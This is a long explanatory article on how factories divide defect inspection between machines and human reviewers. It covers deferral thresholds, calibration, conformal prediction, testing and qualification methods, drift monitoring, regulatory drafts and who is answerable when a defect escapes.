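Review now saves money only when a part's chance of being defective is between about 0.17% and 8.5%. The upper threshold falls so far because scrapping a suspicious part is cheaper than risking that the reviewer will miss a defect. If a part has a 50% chance of being defective, scrapping it costs $10 on average. Reviewing it costs about $101, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the part is defective and the reviewer passes it. Asking a person to confirm the parts the machine rates most likely to be defective makes sense only if good parts are expensive to scrap or the reviewer misses very few defects.

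The table applies this rule to 100,000 parts, 100 of them defective. It assumes the machine has a d′ of 3.2, as in the earlier example, and gives accurate probabilities.

| | Defective parts | Good parts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the machine | 8 | 96,110 |
| Sent to the reviewer | 35 | 3,660 |
| Rejected by the machine | 57 | 130 |

The reviewer catches 28 of the 35 defective parts, so about 15 escape in total. Escapes, scrap and reviews together cost about $22,400. The machine alone, with its threshold at 2%, would let 25 defective parts escape and cost about $36,500.

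In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) derive a break-even price for review by dividing the saving in error costs by the number of items deferred. Their result is about $4.80 per item. A plant whose reviews cost more than that would need to defer fewer parts.

### What breaks the rule

The thresholds work only if the machine's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that 5% of the parts it gives a 5% probability of being defective really are defective. If the true figure is 15%, the rule sends those parts to a reviewer at an expected cost of $31 each, although scrapping them would cost $17 each. To turn anomaly scores into probabilities, somebody has to match the scores to outcomes on labelled parts. Calibration is hardest to check near the lower threshold, because only about ten of every 10,000 parts with a stated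 probability of 0.1% should be defective.

Poor calibration can also waste reviewers' time. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that names the type of defect on a steel surface and calls in a person when its confidence is below 90%. It named 268 of 270 test defects correctly but sent 237 of the images (88%) for review, including both errors. A threshold of 60% would have caught both errors with 14 reviews, but a plant has to choose its threshold before it knows the results.

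A confident error on an unfamiliar defect is more dangerous, because high confidence doesn't trigger a handoff to a person. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Philips shavers designed to address this problem. An anomaly detector first picks out unusual units. A classifier then repeats its prediction with slightly different internal weights, and strong disagreement between the repeats suggests an unfamiliar defect that a person should see.

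The preliminary test used at most 24 images, all showing known types of defect, so it could not show whether the classifier recognises unfamiliar ones. In the simpler version of the task, the repeats agreed so closely that the estimated uncertainty was zero. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues attribute this to the method and the tiny test set rather than to real certainty. Under this design, a defect that the anomaly detector labels as normal also never reaches the classifier.

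Reviewers may also not have time to check every part the rule sends them. At 30 seconds each, the roughly 3,700 reviews in the example would take about 31 hours. A plant with less time should narrow the range from both ends, because review saves the most near 2%, where neither accepting nor rejecting is clearly right. If the plant treated each review as costing $5, the range would shrink to 0.67% to 6.6%, and the reviewer would see about 1,250 parts.

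A change in the defect rate makes the machine's probabilities wrong even if each defect looks the same as before. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, a part with a stated 0.15% probability of being defective has an actual probability of about 1.5%. The machine will accept it, although review would now be worthwhile.

The defect rate among deferred parts also differs from the rate on the line. In the example it is about 0.9%, roughly nine times higher, which may make reviewers more willing to reject parts. But the machine found these defects hard to judge, and people find many of the same ones hard. If the reviewer missed half of them instead of 20%, deferral would lose about three-quarters of its saving. The formula should therefore use the reviewer's error rates on deferred parts, which a test on ordinary production won't measure.

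Thresholds can fail soon after a successful test. In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) studied circuit-board inspection, where cameras flag many good boards and a person checks every flagged one. They trained models to decide which flagged boards could skip that check. They aimed to spare people at least 40% of the false alarms while letting no more than 1% of the defective boards skip review.

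Two models met both targets on average when the test data came from the same period as the training data. On later production data, one let 5% to 9% of defects skip review and the other 10% to 15%. Randomly splitting the older data into training and test sets had hidden the effect of changes over time. A plant should instead set its thresholds on older parts and test them on newer ones.

### Learning to defer

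The cost calculation above assumes that the reviewer misses defects at the same rate on every kind of part. A method called learning to defer instead trains the machine on a particular reviewer's error pattern. The training data contain the correct label and the reviewer's label for each item. The machine has one output for each possible label and one for "defer". Training strengthens the output for the correct label on every item, but strengthens "defer" only on items that the reviewer labeled correctly. In the ideal case, the machine defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the machine to be correct.

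Suppose the machine's confidence is 80% for both a scratch and a pore, and the reviewer judges 95% of scratches but only 60% of pores correctly. The machine should send the scratch to the reviewer and use its own verdict on the pore. The basic method counts all errors equally, so a plant would still have to give missed defects more weight.

A reviewer's error pattern can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a fall in radiologists' detection rate from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings.

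Mou and colleagues therefore built a version that accounts for time and the reviewer's recent results. They tested it on everyday photographs with a simulated reviewer whose accuracy followed that of a real person who tired towards the end. Overall accuracy was 93.7%, against 90.4% for ordinary learning to defer. When they replayed that person's 200 actual answers, the gain was 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.0). Gains for two other people were smaller.

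This version learns about the reviewer only from deferred items, so if it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it cannot detect that the reviewer has recovered. A plant would also need another way to determine the true condition of the deferred parts, since the reviewer's verdict can't be used to check itself.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) points out that choosing between the person and the machine can be worse than combining their information. If the machine can measure a scratch's depth and the inspector can feel whether its edge is sharp, the right verdict may depend on both, and leaving the decision to either one alone would discard the other's evidence.

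### Conformal prediction

Deferral does not always require training on a reviewer's answers. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes using conformal prediction, which turns a machine's scores into sets of possible labels with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poorly calibrated. For inspection, it could work like this:

1. The plant collects parts whose condition it knows and that the machine did not see in training.
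2. For each part, it records how badly the machine's score fitted the true label.
3. It sets a cutoff that about 90% of these parts meet.
4. For a new part, it keeps each label, "good" or "defective", whose fit meets the cutoff.
5. The machine accepts the part if only "good" remains and rejects it if only "defective" remains. If both or neither remain, a person decides.

The method guarantees that the labels it keeps include the true one at least 90% of the time, averaged over all parts. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the known parts and the new ones could swap places without changing the statistics. A new supplier or a dimmer lamp can break that assumption.

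An average over all parts offers almost no protection against rare defects. In a study of medical triage, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give the minimum share of rare cases for which the method must keep the correct label:

1 − α/π, or zero if this is negative

Here α is the permitted error rate and π is how common the rare cases are. With a permitted error rate of 10% and a defect rate of 0.1%, the minimum is zero, so the machine could accept every defective part and still meet its 90% target.

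The remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each label, using only defective parts to set the "defective" cutoff. Across 15 datasets with rare outcomes, Singh and colleagues found that this raised the share of rare cases with the correct label by an average of 61.7 percentage points. But to guarantee that the machine accepts no more than 1% of defective parts on average, the plant needs at least 99 parts known to be defective. With fewer, the method always keeps "defective" as a possibility, so the machine can't accept anything on its own. At a defect rate of one in 1,000, the plant would need about 99,000 parts to find 99 defective ones.

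Even this guarantee is an average over all types of defect, so one rare type could get through every time. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports a related weakness in process data, where the guarantee held least well for readings near the control limits, which are the ones where a reliable decision matters most.

A plant that has examples only of good parts can get a guarantee on false rejects, but not on misses. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that limits how often an anomaly detector flags normal images. Noorani and colleagues developed a method that avoids the exchangeability assumption by adjusting its cutoffs as it goes. However, it needs the true condition of every item afterward, and a plant rarely learns this for the parts it accepts.

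### When people know the machine has abstained

All these methods assume that a person judges a deferred item as well as they would have without the machine. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in the United States. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes.

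Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with an AI system. One group, chosen at random, saw all the system's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the researchers classed the prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Told that the AI deferred |
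|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the predictions were hidden, clinicians no longer gave more unneeded treatments than they did without the AI, but they still missed more needed ones. Clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained failed to give 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked without it, a statistically significant difference. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

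Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions.

Inspectors could make the same mistake. An inspector who sees "uncertain" might reason that the machine would have flagged a real defect, and so search less carefully. If this raised the reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 31% in the worked example, about four more defective parts would escape per 100,000. The risk seems greatest at a station where the machine marks one type of defect but abstains on another, because this setup closely resembles the clinical task.

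The effect may also be smaller in a factory, because a machine that defers a whole part leaves no other predictions on the screen to distract the inspector. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a conservation task in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Inspectors can also gather more evidence by turning the part or measuring it.

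A plant could replace the label "uncertain" with a message that about one in 100 deferred parts is defective, compared with one in 1,000 of all parts on the line. This would correct the idea that deferral means "probably fine", but nobody appears to have tested such a message on inspectors.

### Industrial tests of deferral

Recent industrial studies show that machines can often identify the items they are likely to get wrong. Chu and Chung (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*, tested a system that names the pattern formed by failed chips on a silicon wafer. It classified 94.2% of wafers automatically and got 99.75% of those right. For the rest, its best guess was right only about three-quarters of the time. The 99.75% figure is high partly because about 85% of the test wafers had no pattern, which made them easy to classify.

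Chu and Chung also added a simpler kind of review. For 1.9% of wafers, the system gave an engineer two similar patterns to choose between, and another 3.8% went to full review. If choosing between two patterns costs a fifth as much as a full review, this option lowers the total cost by 19% in their model. But the model leaves out the cost of reviewers' mistakes, and in about 5% of the two-pattern cases neither pattern was correct.

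Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, tested abstention on 266,170 medical device reports from a US Food and Drug Administration database. Letting the machine abstain on 10% of reports reduced the error rate on the rest by 48%. They did not study what happens to the other 10%.

None of these industrial studies measured how accurately people judged the items the machine passed to them. That omission matters because, as *READY or Not* (2026) argues about AI agents in business, a deferral rate alone doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases. Before relying on deferral, a plant can test its reviewers on deferred parts whose condition is already known, with the machine's message on the screen. It can then use their error rates to set the two thresholds.

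## How can a plant know that the division of work is holding?

The error rates a plant measures when it sets up an inspection can change afterwards, and missed defects are much harder to notice than false rejects. Rejected parts stay in a bin where somebody can check them again, while defective parts that pass inspection leave with thousands of good ones that nobody has a reason to re-examine. A plant that rechecks only its rejects learns its false reject rate but nothing about the defects it missed. Customer returns reveal some of those defects, but late, and many customers never complain.

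A plant can't rely on its reject count to show that a machine has stopped detecting defects. Suppose a machine inspects 100,000 parts a day and, as in the first worked example, rejects 90 defective parts and 999 good ones. Chance alone gives that total of 1,089 a standard deviation of about 33. If the machine stopped detecting defects altogether but kept making its usual false rejects, the count would fall to about 999, and on most days it would still be within the limits of a control chart.

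### Repeated judgements of known parts

In an attribute agreement analysis, several inspectors judge the same parts more than once, in random order and without seeing earlier answers. The plant already knows the true condition of each part, and it can run the machine on the same set.

Suppose two inspectors each reject five of 100 parts, but only one part is the same. They agree on 92 parts, yet two people who rejected 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. Analysts correct for this with kappa, which uses the same formula as error consistency but compares accept-or-reject verdicts:

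κ = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

A kappa of 0.16 means that agreement is barely better than chance. Kappa also depends on the share of defective parts in the set, so a plant should compare values only between sets where that share is similar.

The remedy depends on the pattern of disagreement. An inspector who contradicts their own earlier verdicts may be working with a vague standard or in poor viewing conditions. If inspectors are each consistent but differ from one another, they probably have different thresholds and need to calibrate them. Errors that all the inspectors share can be found only by comparing their verdicts with the true condition.

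### Seeded defects

Inspectors may be more careful during an agreement analysis than in ordinary work because they are being tested. To test ordinary performance, a plant can slip known defective items, called seeded defects, into normal production. The plant must be able to retrieve every seeded item, but inspectors must not recognise them. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) recommends invisible marks for the defective containers in test kits.

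A test with only a few seeded defects proves little. An inspection that detects only 74% of defects still has about a 5% chance of finding ten out of ten. To show at 95% confidence that it detects at least 90%, an inspection has to find 29 out of 29. Each type of defect needs its own test of this size, because finding scratches doesn't show that the inspection can find cracks.

Seeds also make defects more common, which can make people better at finding them, as extra targets did in the experiment by Becker and colleagues. If one part in 1,000 is defective, adding one seed per 1,000 parts doubles the defect rate. A plant that seeds for only one week a year may therefore measure a higher detection rate than its inspectors reach during the rest of the year. Permanent seeding avoids this because inspectors are always tested under their normal working conditions.

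### Detection as a function of size

A single detection rate depends on how many large, easy defects are in the test. Engineers who look for cracks therefore estimate a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw of each size. For results recorded as found or missed, a common form is:

POD(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(β₁ + β₂a)))

Here *a* is the flaw's size, and engineers choose β₁ and β₂ to fit the test results. If β₁ is −4 and β₂ is 4 per millimetre, inspectors find 12% of cracks 0.5 mm long, 50% of those 1 mm long and 98% of those 2 mm long. Detection reaches 90% at about 1.55 mm.

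Because the fit is uncertain, engineers often quote a larger flaw size, at which they can be 95% confident that detection is at least 90%. Meyer, Lareau and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Literature for Model Assisted Probability of Detection*, note that critics consider this "90/95" criterion arbitrary. The criterion is still more useful than a percentage alone because it gives the flaw size that the inspection can reliably rule out.

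Averaging several inspectors' detection curves can make an inspection look safer than it is. In the FAA study, an average would have hidden the inspector who needed cracks of 0.91 inches to reach a 90% detection rate. Meyer and colleagues describe a proposal to use instead the curve that 95% of inspection teams would match or beat.

A curve drawn from maintenance records is also too optimistic. When an inspector finds a crack, engineers can estimate its size at earlier inspections and count those inspections as misses. But cracks that nobody has found never enter the data. Laboratory tests have a similar bias because they leave out deadlines, heat and other pressures of real work.

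### Auditing accepted parts

Only an audit of accepted parts directly measures the quality of what the plant is about to ship. Suppose the plant wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of its outgoing parts are defective. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, a random sample of n parts would contain no defects with probability 0.999ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, so finding no defects in a sample of that size supports the claim at 95% confidence.

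If the auditor misses one defect in five, they would find defects in only 0.08% of parts when the defect rate is at the limit, so the sample has to grow to about 3,750 parts. Finding a defect does not necessarily disprove the claim, but a plan that allows for a defect in the sample needs a larger sample.

| Defects the audit may find | Parts needed, perfect auditor | Parts needed, auditor misses one in five |
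|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,750 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 5,950 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 7,900 |

The plant has to choose a row before the audit starts, because extending the audit whenever a defect turns up weakens the guarantee. The first row is strict. Even if only 0.05% of outgoing parts were defective, which is half the permitted rate, a perfect auditor would find at least one defect in 3,000 parts 78% of the time.

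Even 3,750 parts may be too few. Defective parts reach the audit because an earlier check missed them, so they tend to be hard to detect. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.3, a person who found 80% of all defects found only 44% of those the machine had missed. An auditor who also found only 44% would have to examine about 6,800 clean parts. If the auditor cannot see a type of defect, no sample is large enough, and the plant needs another method, such as an electrical test or cutting parts open.

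An audit can also succeed without showing that the inspection works. If only 0.1% of parts are defective before inspection, the outgoing rate would be about 0.1% with no inspection at all. Halving the limit on the outgoing defect rate would double the number of parts to audit. Seeding a few dozen defects of each known type reveals far more about the detection rate, but an audit can find defects that nobody thought to seed.

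### How medicine makers test inspection

Manufacturers of injectable medicines combine most of these methods, because they must inspect every container for particles, cracks and other faults. In the guide by Posset and colleagues, human inspectors requalify at least every 12 months on a kit of known containers. They must find all the critical defects and enough of the major ones, while keeping false rejects below a set limit, for example 5–10%. Staff run a test kit through an automated machine before and after every batch, and people inspect a random sample of the containers the machine accepted.

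The batch test can be easy to pass, because the kit may contain only the more obvious defects, such as big particles and empty containers. A machine that could no longer detect small particles could still pass. The sample also provides only weak evidence about a single batch. Finding no critical defects in 500 containers shows only that fewer than about 0.6% of the batch have one. Posset and colleagues recommend following these results from batch to batch. Six clean samples of 500 can be counted as one sample of 3,000 if the machine and the product have not changed in between.

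If a sample exceeds its limits, the manufacturer inspects the whole batch again. Posset and colleagues warn that a machine that missed certain defects the first time is likely to miss them again, so somebody has to decide whether a different method is needed.

### The Knapp test

Before a machine takes over from people, the manufacturer has to show that it detects defects at least as well. The usual method is the Knapp test, named after Julius Knapp, who published it with Harold Kushner in 1980. La Vague's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how LEO Pharma applied it to particles at its site in Vernouillet, France:

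1. Staff assembled a kit in which 10% of the containers held a particle.
2. Five inspectors each inspected the kit ten times, giving 50 verdicts on every container.
3. Containers that the inspectors rejected at least 70% of the time formed the "reject zone".
4. The average rejection rate in that zone became the benchmark.
5. The machine inspected the same containers repeatedly, and its average rate in the zone had to be at least as high.

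LEO Pharma first ran the kit through the machine 50 times, which produced about 4,000 image sequences. Staff had to check them, because the machine might have rejected a container for a harmless bubble instead of the particle. Tables by Knapp and his later co-author Lee Abramson give the number of runs needed for 95% confidence. With 80 containers in the reject zone and a rejection rate of 88%, 12 runs are enough, while with 30 containers, 31 runs are needed.

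A machine can pass on its average score while always missing a dangerous defect. If inspectors reject each of ten defective containers 85% of the time, a machine that always rejects nine and never rejects the tenth scores 90% and passes. The tenth might hold the only glass fibre in the kit. Posset and colleagues recommend comparing results by category of defect, which helps only if the categories are narrow enough. The score also doesn't count false rejects, so a plant has to set a separate limit for them; otherwise, a machine that rejected everything would score 100% and pass.

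The benchmark is probably higher than inspectors achieve in daily work, where far fewer than 10% of containers are defective. This makes it a cautious standard for judging a machine, but it overstates how well manual inspection works.

Knapp data could also show how often people and machines miss the same defects, which hardly any published factory study has measured. The plant already has the human and machine rejection rates for every container. It can multiply the two miss rates for each defective container, then average the results to estimate the share that would get past both if they worked separately. The calculation has to include defective containers outside the reject zone, because people find those hard to detect.

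### What Annex 22 would require

The European Union plans to add an annex on AI to its rules for making medicines. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, consulted on a draft between July and October 2025. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the draft attracted about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of 2026, but the annex was still a draft on 4 November.

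The consultation text, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input, so it excludes large language models from these critical tasks. That exclusion may change, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA was reassessing it and had scheduled a workshop for summer 2026.

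Many of the draft's rules concern test data. The data should cover common and rare variations and include enough examples of every subgroup, such as each type and severity of defect. Several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests may confirm the labels. Developers should never have had access to the test data. The manufacturer should also record how often it uses the data, because a team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes has in effect trained the model on the test data.

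A "no decrease" rule requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Manufacturers therefore have to measure how well their inspectors perform before they install the model, which many plants in other industries never do.

For **human review**, the draft lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the manufacturer must then define that person's responsibility, monitor their performance and keep records. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output. These requirements are sensible, but they could miss a problem seen in the Siemens experiment, where workers who saw only a score made a good machine's results worse. Monitoring the operator would reveal this only if the manufacturer compared the operator's decisions with the machine's own. The draft does not specifically require testing the operator and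 the machine together.

The manufacturer should decide whether to retest whenever the model, the surrounding system, the process or the physical objects being inspected change, and it has to justify any decision not to. A new glass supplier could therefore require a new test even if the software hasn't changed.

### Nuclear and aerospace testing

Nuclear plants have long used blind tests, in which an examiner has to find flaws in samples without knowing where they are. These tests ensure that the equipment, procedure and examiner can find flaws under good conditions, but Sanquist and colleagues describe inspections that failed anyway. At the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, examiners found cracks in 2007 that had been present during inspections in 1999 and 2005. The qualified procedure gave vague guidance on interpreting signals, and the test had not adequately represented the plant's difficult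 conditions.

*Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), from the European nuclear inspection network ENIQ, extends this approach to AI. It considers four arrangements: the model separately screens data a person has analysed, alerts a person who still examines everything, selects the areas a person examines, or works alone. All four require qualification. Even separate screening does, because knowing the model's results may influence the person.

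In June 2025, the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first to use AI to evaluate data in a qualified nuclear ultrasonic inspection, according to *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing at Swedish Nuclear*, from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT). The software marks possible defects for experts to review, and ASNT stresses that the experts make the final decisions. Under ENIQ's scheme, however, the model alone clears the areas it leaves unmarked, so its detection rate matters more than the experts' skill at reviewing.

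PNNL, a US national laboratory, compared two commercial models for the NRC. Only one detected every flaw, but it also made more false calls, so it may have had a lower threshold for reporting a flaw.

In aerospace, engineers use inspection results to decide how long a part can stay in service. They need to know how large a crack inspectors might have missed, because it will keep growing until the next inspection. Lindgren writes in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* that such decisions require validation with statistical bounds on performance. A benchmark average cannot provide those bounds. A factory that inspects each part only once has more reason to ask for them than an airline does, because it has no later inspection to catch a missed defect.

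These fields agree on keeping a qualified model fixed. ASTM (2021) limits its guide on software-assisted defect recognition to systems whose code and settings do not change after qualification. ENIQ suggests that a second copy could learn from new data in the background, but inspectors could not use its results until it passed its own qualification. Keeping the model fixed gives up some improvement, but the test results still apply to the system in use.

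### Watching for drift

ENIQ recommends watching false calls to catch a decline in a fixed model, because there are many more opportunities to make a false call than to miss a flaw. On the line that makes 100,000 parts a day, a rise in the false reject rate from 1% to 1.1% adds about 100 rejects a day. That is about three standard deviations of the daily count, so a control chart has a good chance of showing the rise within a day or two.

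This warning works only for changes that make good parts look strange. A film of dirt on the lens can blur both harmless marks and real scratches, so false rejects and detections fall together. A plant should investigate an unexplained fall in rejects as seriously as a rise. Tesla's missing labels show how long such a fault can last.

The plant can catch this earlier with a few reference parts if it records their scores as well as the verdicts. Suppose the rejection threshold is 60 and a reference part with a scratch has always scored about 95. If its score falls to 75 over a month, the machine still rejects the part, but parts with fainter scratches may already be passing.

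Comparing each result only with the last one can hide a slow change. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) describes a crack at the Palisades plant in Michigan that grew for 12 years while analysts compared each examination with the most recent one. The growth was obvious across a longer series of examinations. Factories should likewise compare today's scores with those from the original qualification as well as last week's.

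Overall figures can hide a problem in one part of the plant. The consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online describes a client whose AI tool classified the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Every classification looked plausible to the people who approved it, but months of results, separated by site, showed that the tool never rated anything at one packaging site as high risk. Its developers had trained it on data from a sterile manufacturing site, and it relied on words such as "sterile". A plant can check for similar problems by separating its inspection results by line, supplier, shift and type of defect.

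A factory that stores its images can audit old decisions, as nuclear plants have done with recorded ultrasound data. Sanquist and Harrison recommend having two analysts read the same data without seeing each other's conclusions. A factory could do this with a random sample of accepted images.

### When to test again

Annual tests are useful, but many failures will not wait for the anniversary. The following events justify an earlier one.

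| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| New software, threshold or training data | The machine on the full set of known parts, then the person and machine together |
| New supplier, product variant, lamp or lens | The machine on parts photographed under the new conditions |
| A reference part fails or its score drifts | The machine, after holding the parts made since the last good result |
| Rejects, deferrals or overruled verdicts shift without explanation | Seeded defects and an audit of accepted parts |
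| An audit or customer finds a new type of defect | Both judges, with examples added to the test set |
| Faster pace, fewer staff, or a new display or procedure | The person and machine together |

The time between tests determines how much product is in doubt after a failed test. At 2,000 parts an hour, testing every eight hours can leave up to 16,000 parts in doubt, while testing every hour limits the number to 2,000. If parts leave the plant before the next test, a failed test can lead to a recall instead of a re-inspection.

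### Testing the pair

Testing the person and the machine separately cannot show how the machine's verdict changes the person's behaviour. The plant needs results for the machine alone, for the person without the machine's output, and for the person with that output on the screen at normal speed. Meyer and colleagues describe a study in which people made more errors measuring flaws when they worked with redundancy, so the person tested should also know what checks will follow, as in normal work.

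In an ordinary test, the machine correctly flags most of the defective parts, so the test shows little about how well the person catches the machine's errors. If the machine misses 10% of defects, a test with 100 defective parts includes only about ten misses. The plant should therefore collect defective parts that the machine is known to pass and mix them into the parts the person inspects, with the machine's real verdict showing. It should also include good parts that the machine flags and defective parts where the machine highlights the wrong area.

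Suppose inspectors find 44% of the machine's misses when they work alone but only 25% when they see its verdict, as in the earlier estimate. With about 100 parts the machine missed in each condition, the plant would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Smaller plants can collect that many over several months, as long as the station stays the same.

The plant still needs the separate tests to find the cause of a decline. If the machine's detection rate has fallen, the plant should check its cameras and software. If the machine's and the inspectors' separate rates are steady but they perform worse together, the more likely causes are the display, the pace of work or what the inspectors have come to expect from the machine.

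## Who answers for a defect that gets through?

Suppose a plant makes steel brackets that hold car brakes in place. A camera checks each bracket for cracks. An inspector then sees the result and has three seconds to accept or reject the part. One cracked bracket passes both checks, and months later it breaks and injures a driver.

"Who was responsible?" can mean who had the task, who had the authority, or who is answerable. The task here is looking for cracks. Authority is the power to decide how the inspection works and what happens to the parts. Being answerable means having to explain the result, put it right and accept the consequences. A carpenter who makes and sells a chair has all three, but a factory divides them.

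| | Task | Authority | Answerable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Checks each bracket and the camera's verdict | Can reject a bracket but not slow the line | The employer |
| Quality manager | Reviews test results | Approves the camera's threshold | The company's directors |
| Manufacturer | Makes and sells the brackets | Sets the budget, pace and staffing | Customers, regulators and courts |
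| System supplier | Builds and updates the software | Chooses the training data and the display | The manufacturer, under their contract |

The camera does much of the searching, but only people and companies can be held responsible for the result. An investigator who asks only who handled the bracket last will blame the inspector, even though the inspector had the least authority over the inspection.

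### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

Her main industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

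Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage treated their actions in isolation. The filter system that set off the accident had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners to save time and money.

Her cases show that misplaced blame happens, but she chose famous accidents, so they don't show how often. The official investigation of Three Mile Island was less one-sided than the headlines. It described systemic problems, but still concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

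A factory inspector is more likely to be reprimanded or dismissed than sued, because an injured driver will normally sue a company. However, Elish notes that the safety driver in a fatal 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber car faced possible criminal charges. If an investigation blames the inspector and ends with retraining, the plant keeps the same threshold and pace, and the next cracked bracket will probably get through too.

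### An inspector with three seconds

An inspector who spends three seconds on each bracket sees 7,200 of them in six hours of inspection. If one in 1,000 is cracked and the camera misses 10% of those, the inspector receives an average of 0.72 cracked brackets per shift that the camera has marked "good".

In the earlier rough estimates, a person caught 25% of the machine's misses when its verdict was on the screen, and 44% without it. Over a year of 220 shifts, about 119 cracked brackets would get past this inspector at the 25% rate, and about 89 at the 44% rate.

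An inspector who performs as the plant should expect therefore lets through a cracked bracket about every two shifts, so a single escape is very weak evidence of carelessness. About 30 of the 119 escapes result from showing the verdict, which was the station designer's choice. The other 89 would happen anyway, and the plant could reduce them only by improving the inspection, for instance with a better camera, a slower pace or an extra test. The true figures could well be worse, because the estimates do not come from people working at three seconds per item.

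A fairer way to judge the inspector is to seed similar cracked brackets at the same station and see whether colleagues working at the same speed catch them. If most of them also miss the cracks, the station is the problem. If only this inspector keeps missing them, the plant should find out why. The cause may be poor eyesight or missing training. Inspectors should still answer for things they control, such as skipping brackets or hiding a known fault.

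### The case for naming a person

If no one person is answerable, everyone can assume that somebody else is checking. The circuit-board inspectors who found fewer defects with a robot partner may have made that assumption. A named person has a reason to question a doubtful threshold and insist on another test. Companies could also misuse Elish's argument by blaming "the system" for every failure, which would leave nobody responsible for fixing it.

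Under European medicines law, a "Qualified Person" must certify each batch before the manufacturer can sell it. That person judges whether the records and tests justify releasing the batch, and can refuse, but doesn't look at every vial. On the bracket line, the equivalent would be a quality manager who releases each day's production after seeing the results for seeded defects and reference parts.

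Naming a person is therefore compatible with Elish's argument, provided that person could have prevented the failure. To stop a defect, a person needs the time and information to notice it, the skill to recognise it as a defect and the power to act. If any of these is missing, even a diligent person may be unable to stop the defect, and it is unfair to hold them answerable for it.

A plant can check whether inspectors have enough time, information and skill. For time, it can measure how many defects they miss at the normal pace and at a slower one. In the IBM chip study, 50% more time per chip prevented about 29% of the misses. Whoever set the pace should answer for the misses that more time would have prevented. For information, inspectors need a clear standard, a good view of the part and a list of the defects the machine tends to miss. For skill, they need to have recently passed a test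 on the type of defect in question.

Power to stop the line means little if using it costs the worker money. In the earlier example, stopping was worthwhile for the plant once the chance of a real fault passed 25%. Suppose a worker loses a $50 bonus for a needless stop. The worker would also lose $50 for letting a real fault run, but managers trace only one such fault in ten back to a worker. If p is the chance of a real fault, the worker's expected losses are:

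stop: 50(1 − p)

carry on: 0.1 × 50p = 5p

Stopping costs the worker less only when p is above 50 ÷ 55, or about 91%. Between 25% and 91%, the bonus scheme rewards the worker for not stopping, which is worse for the plant. The manager who designed the scheme should answer for the resulting delays.

### Recalls and compensation

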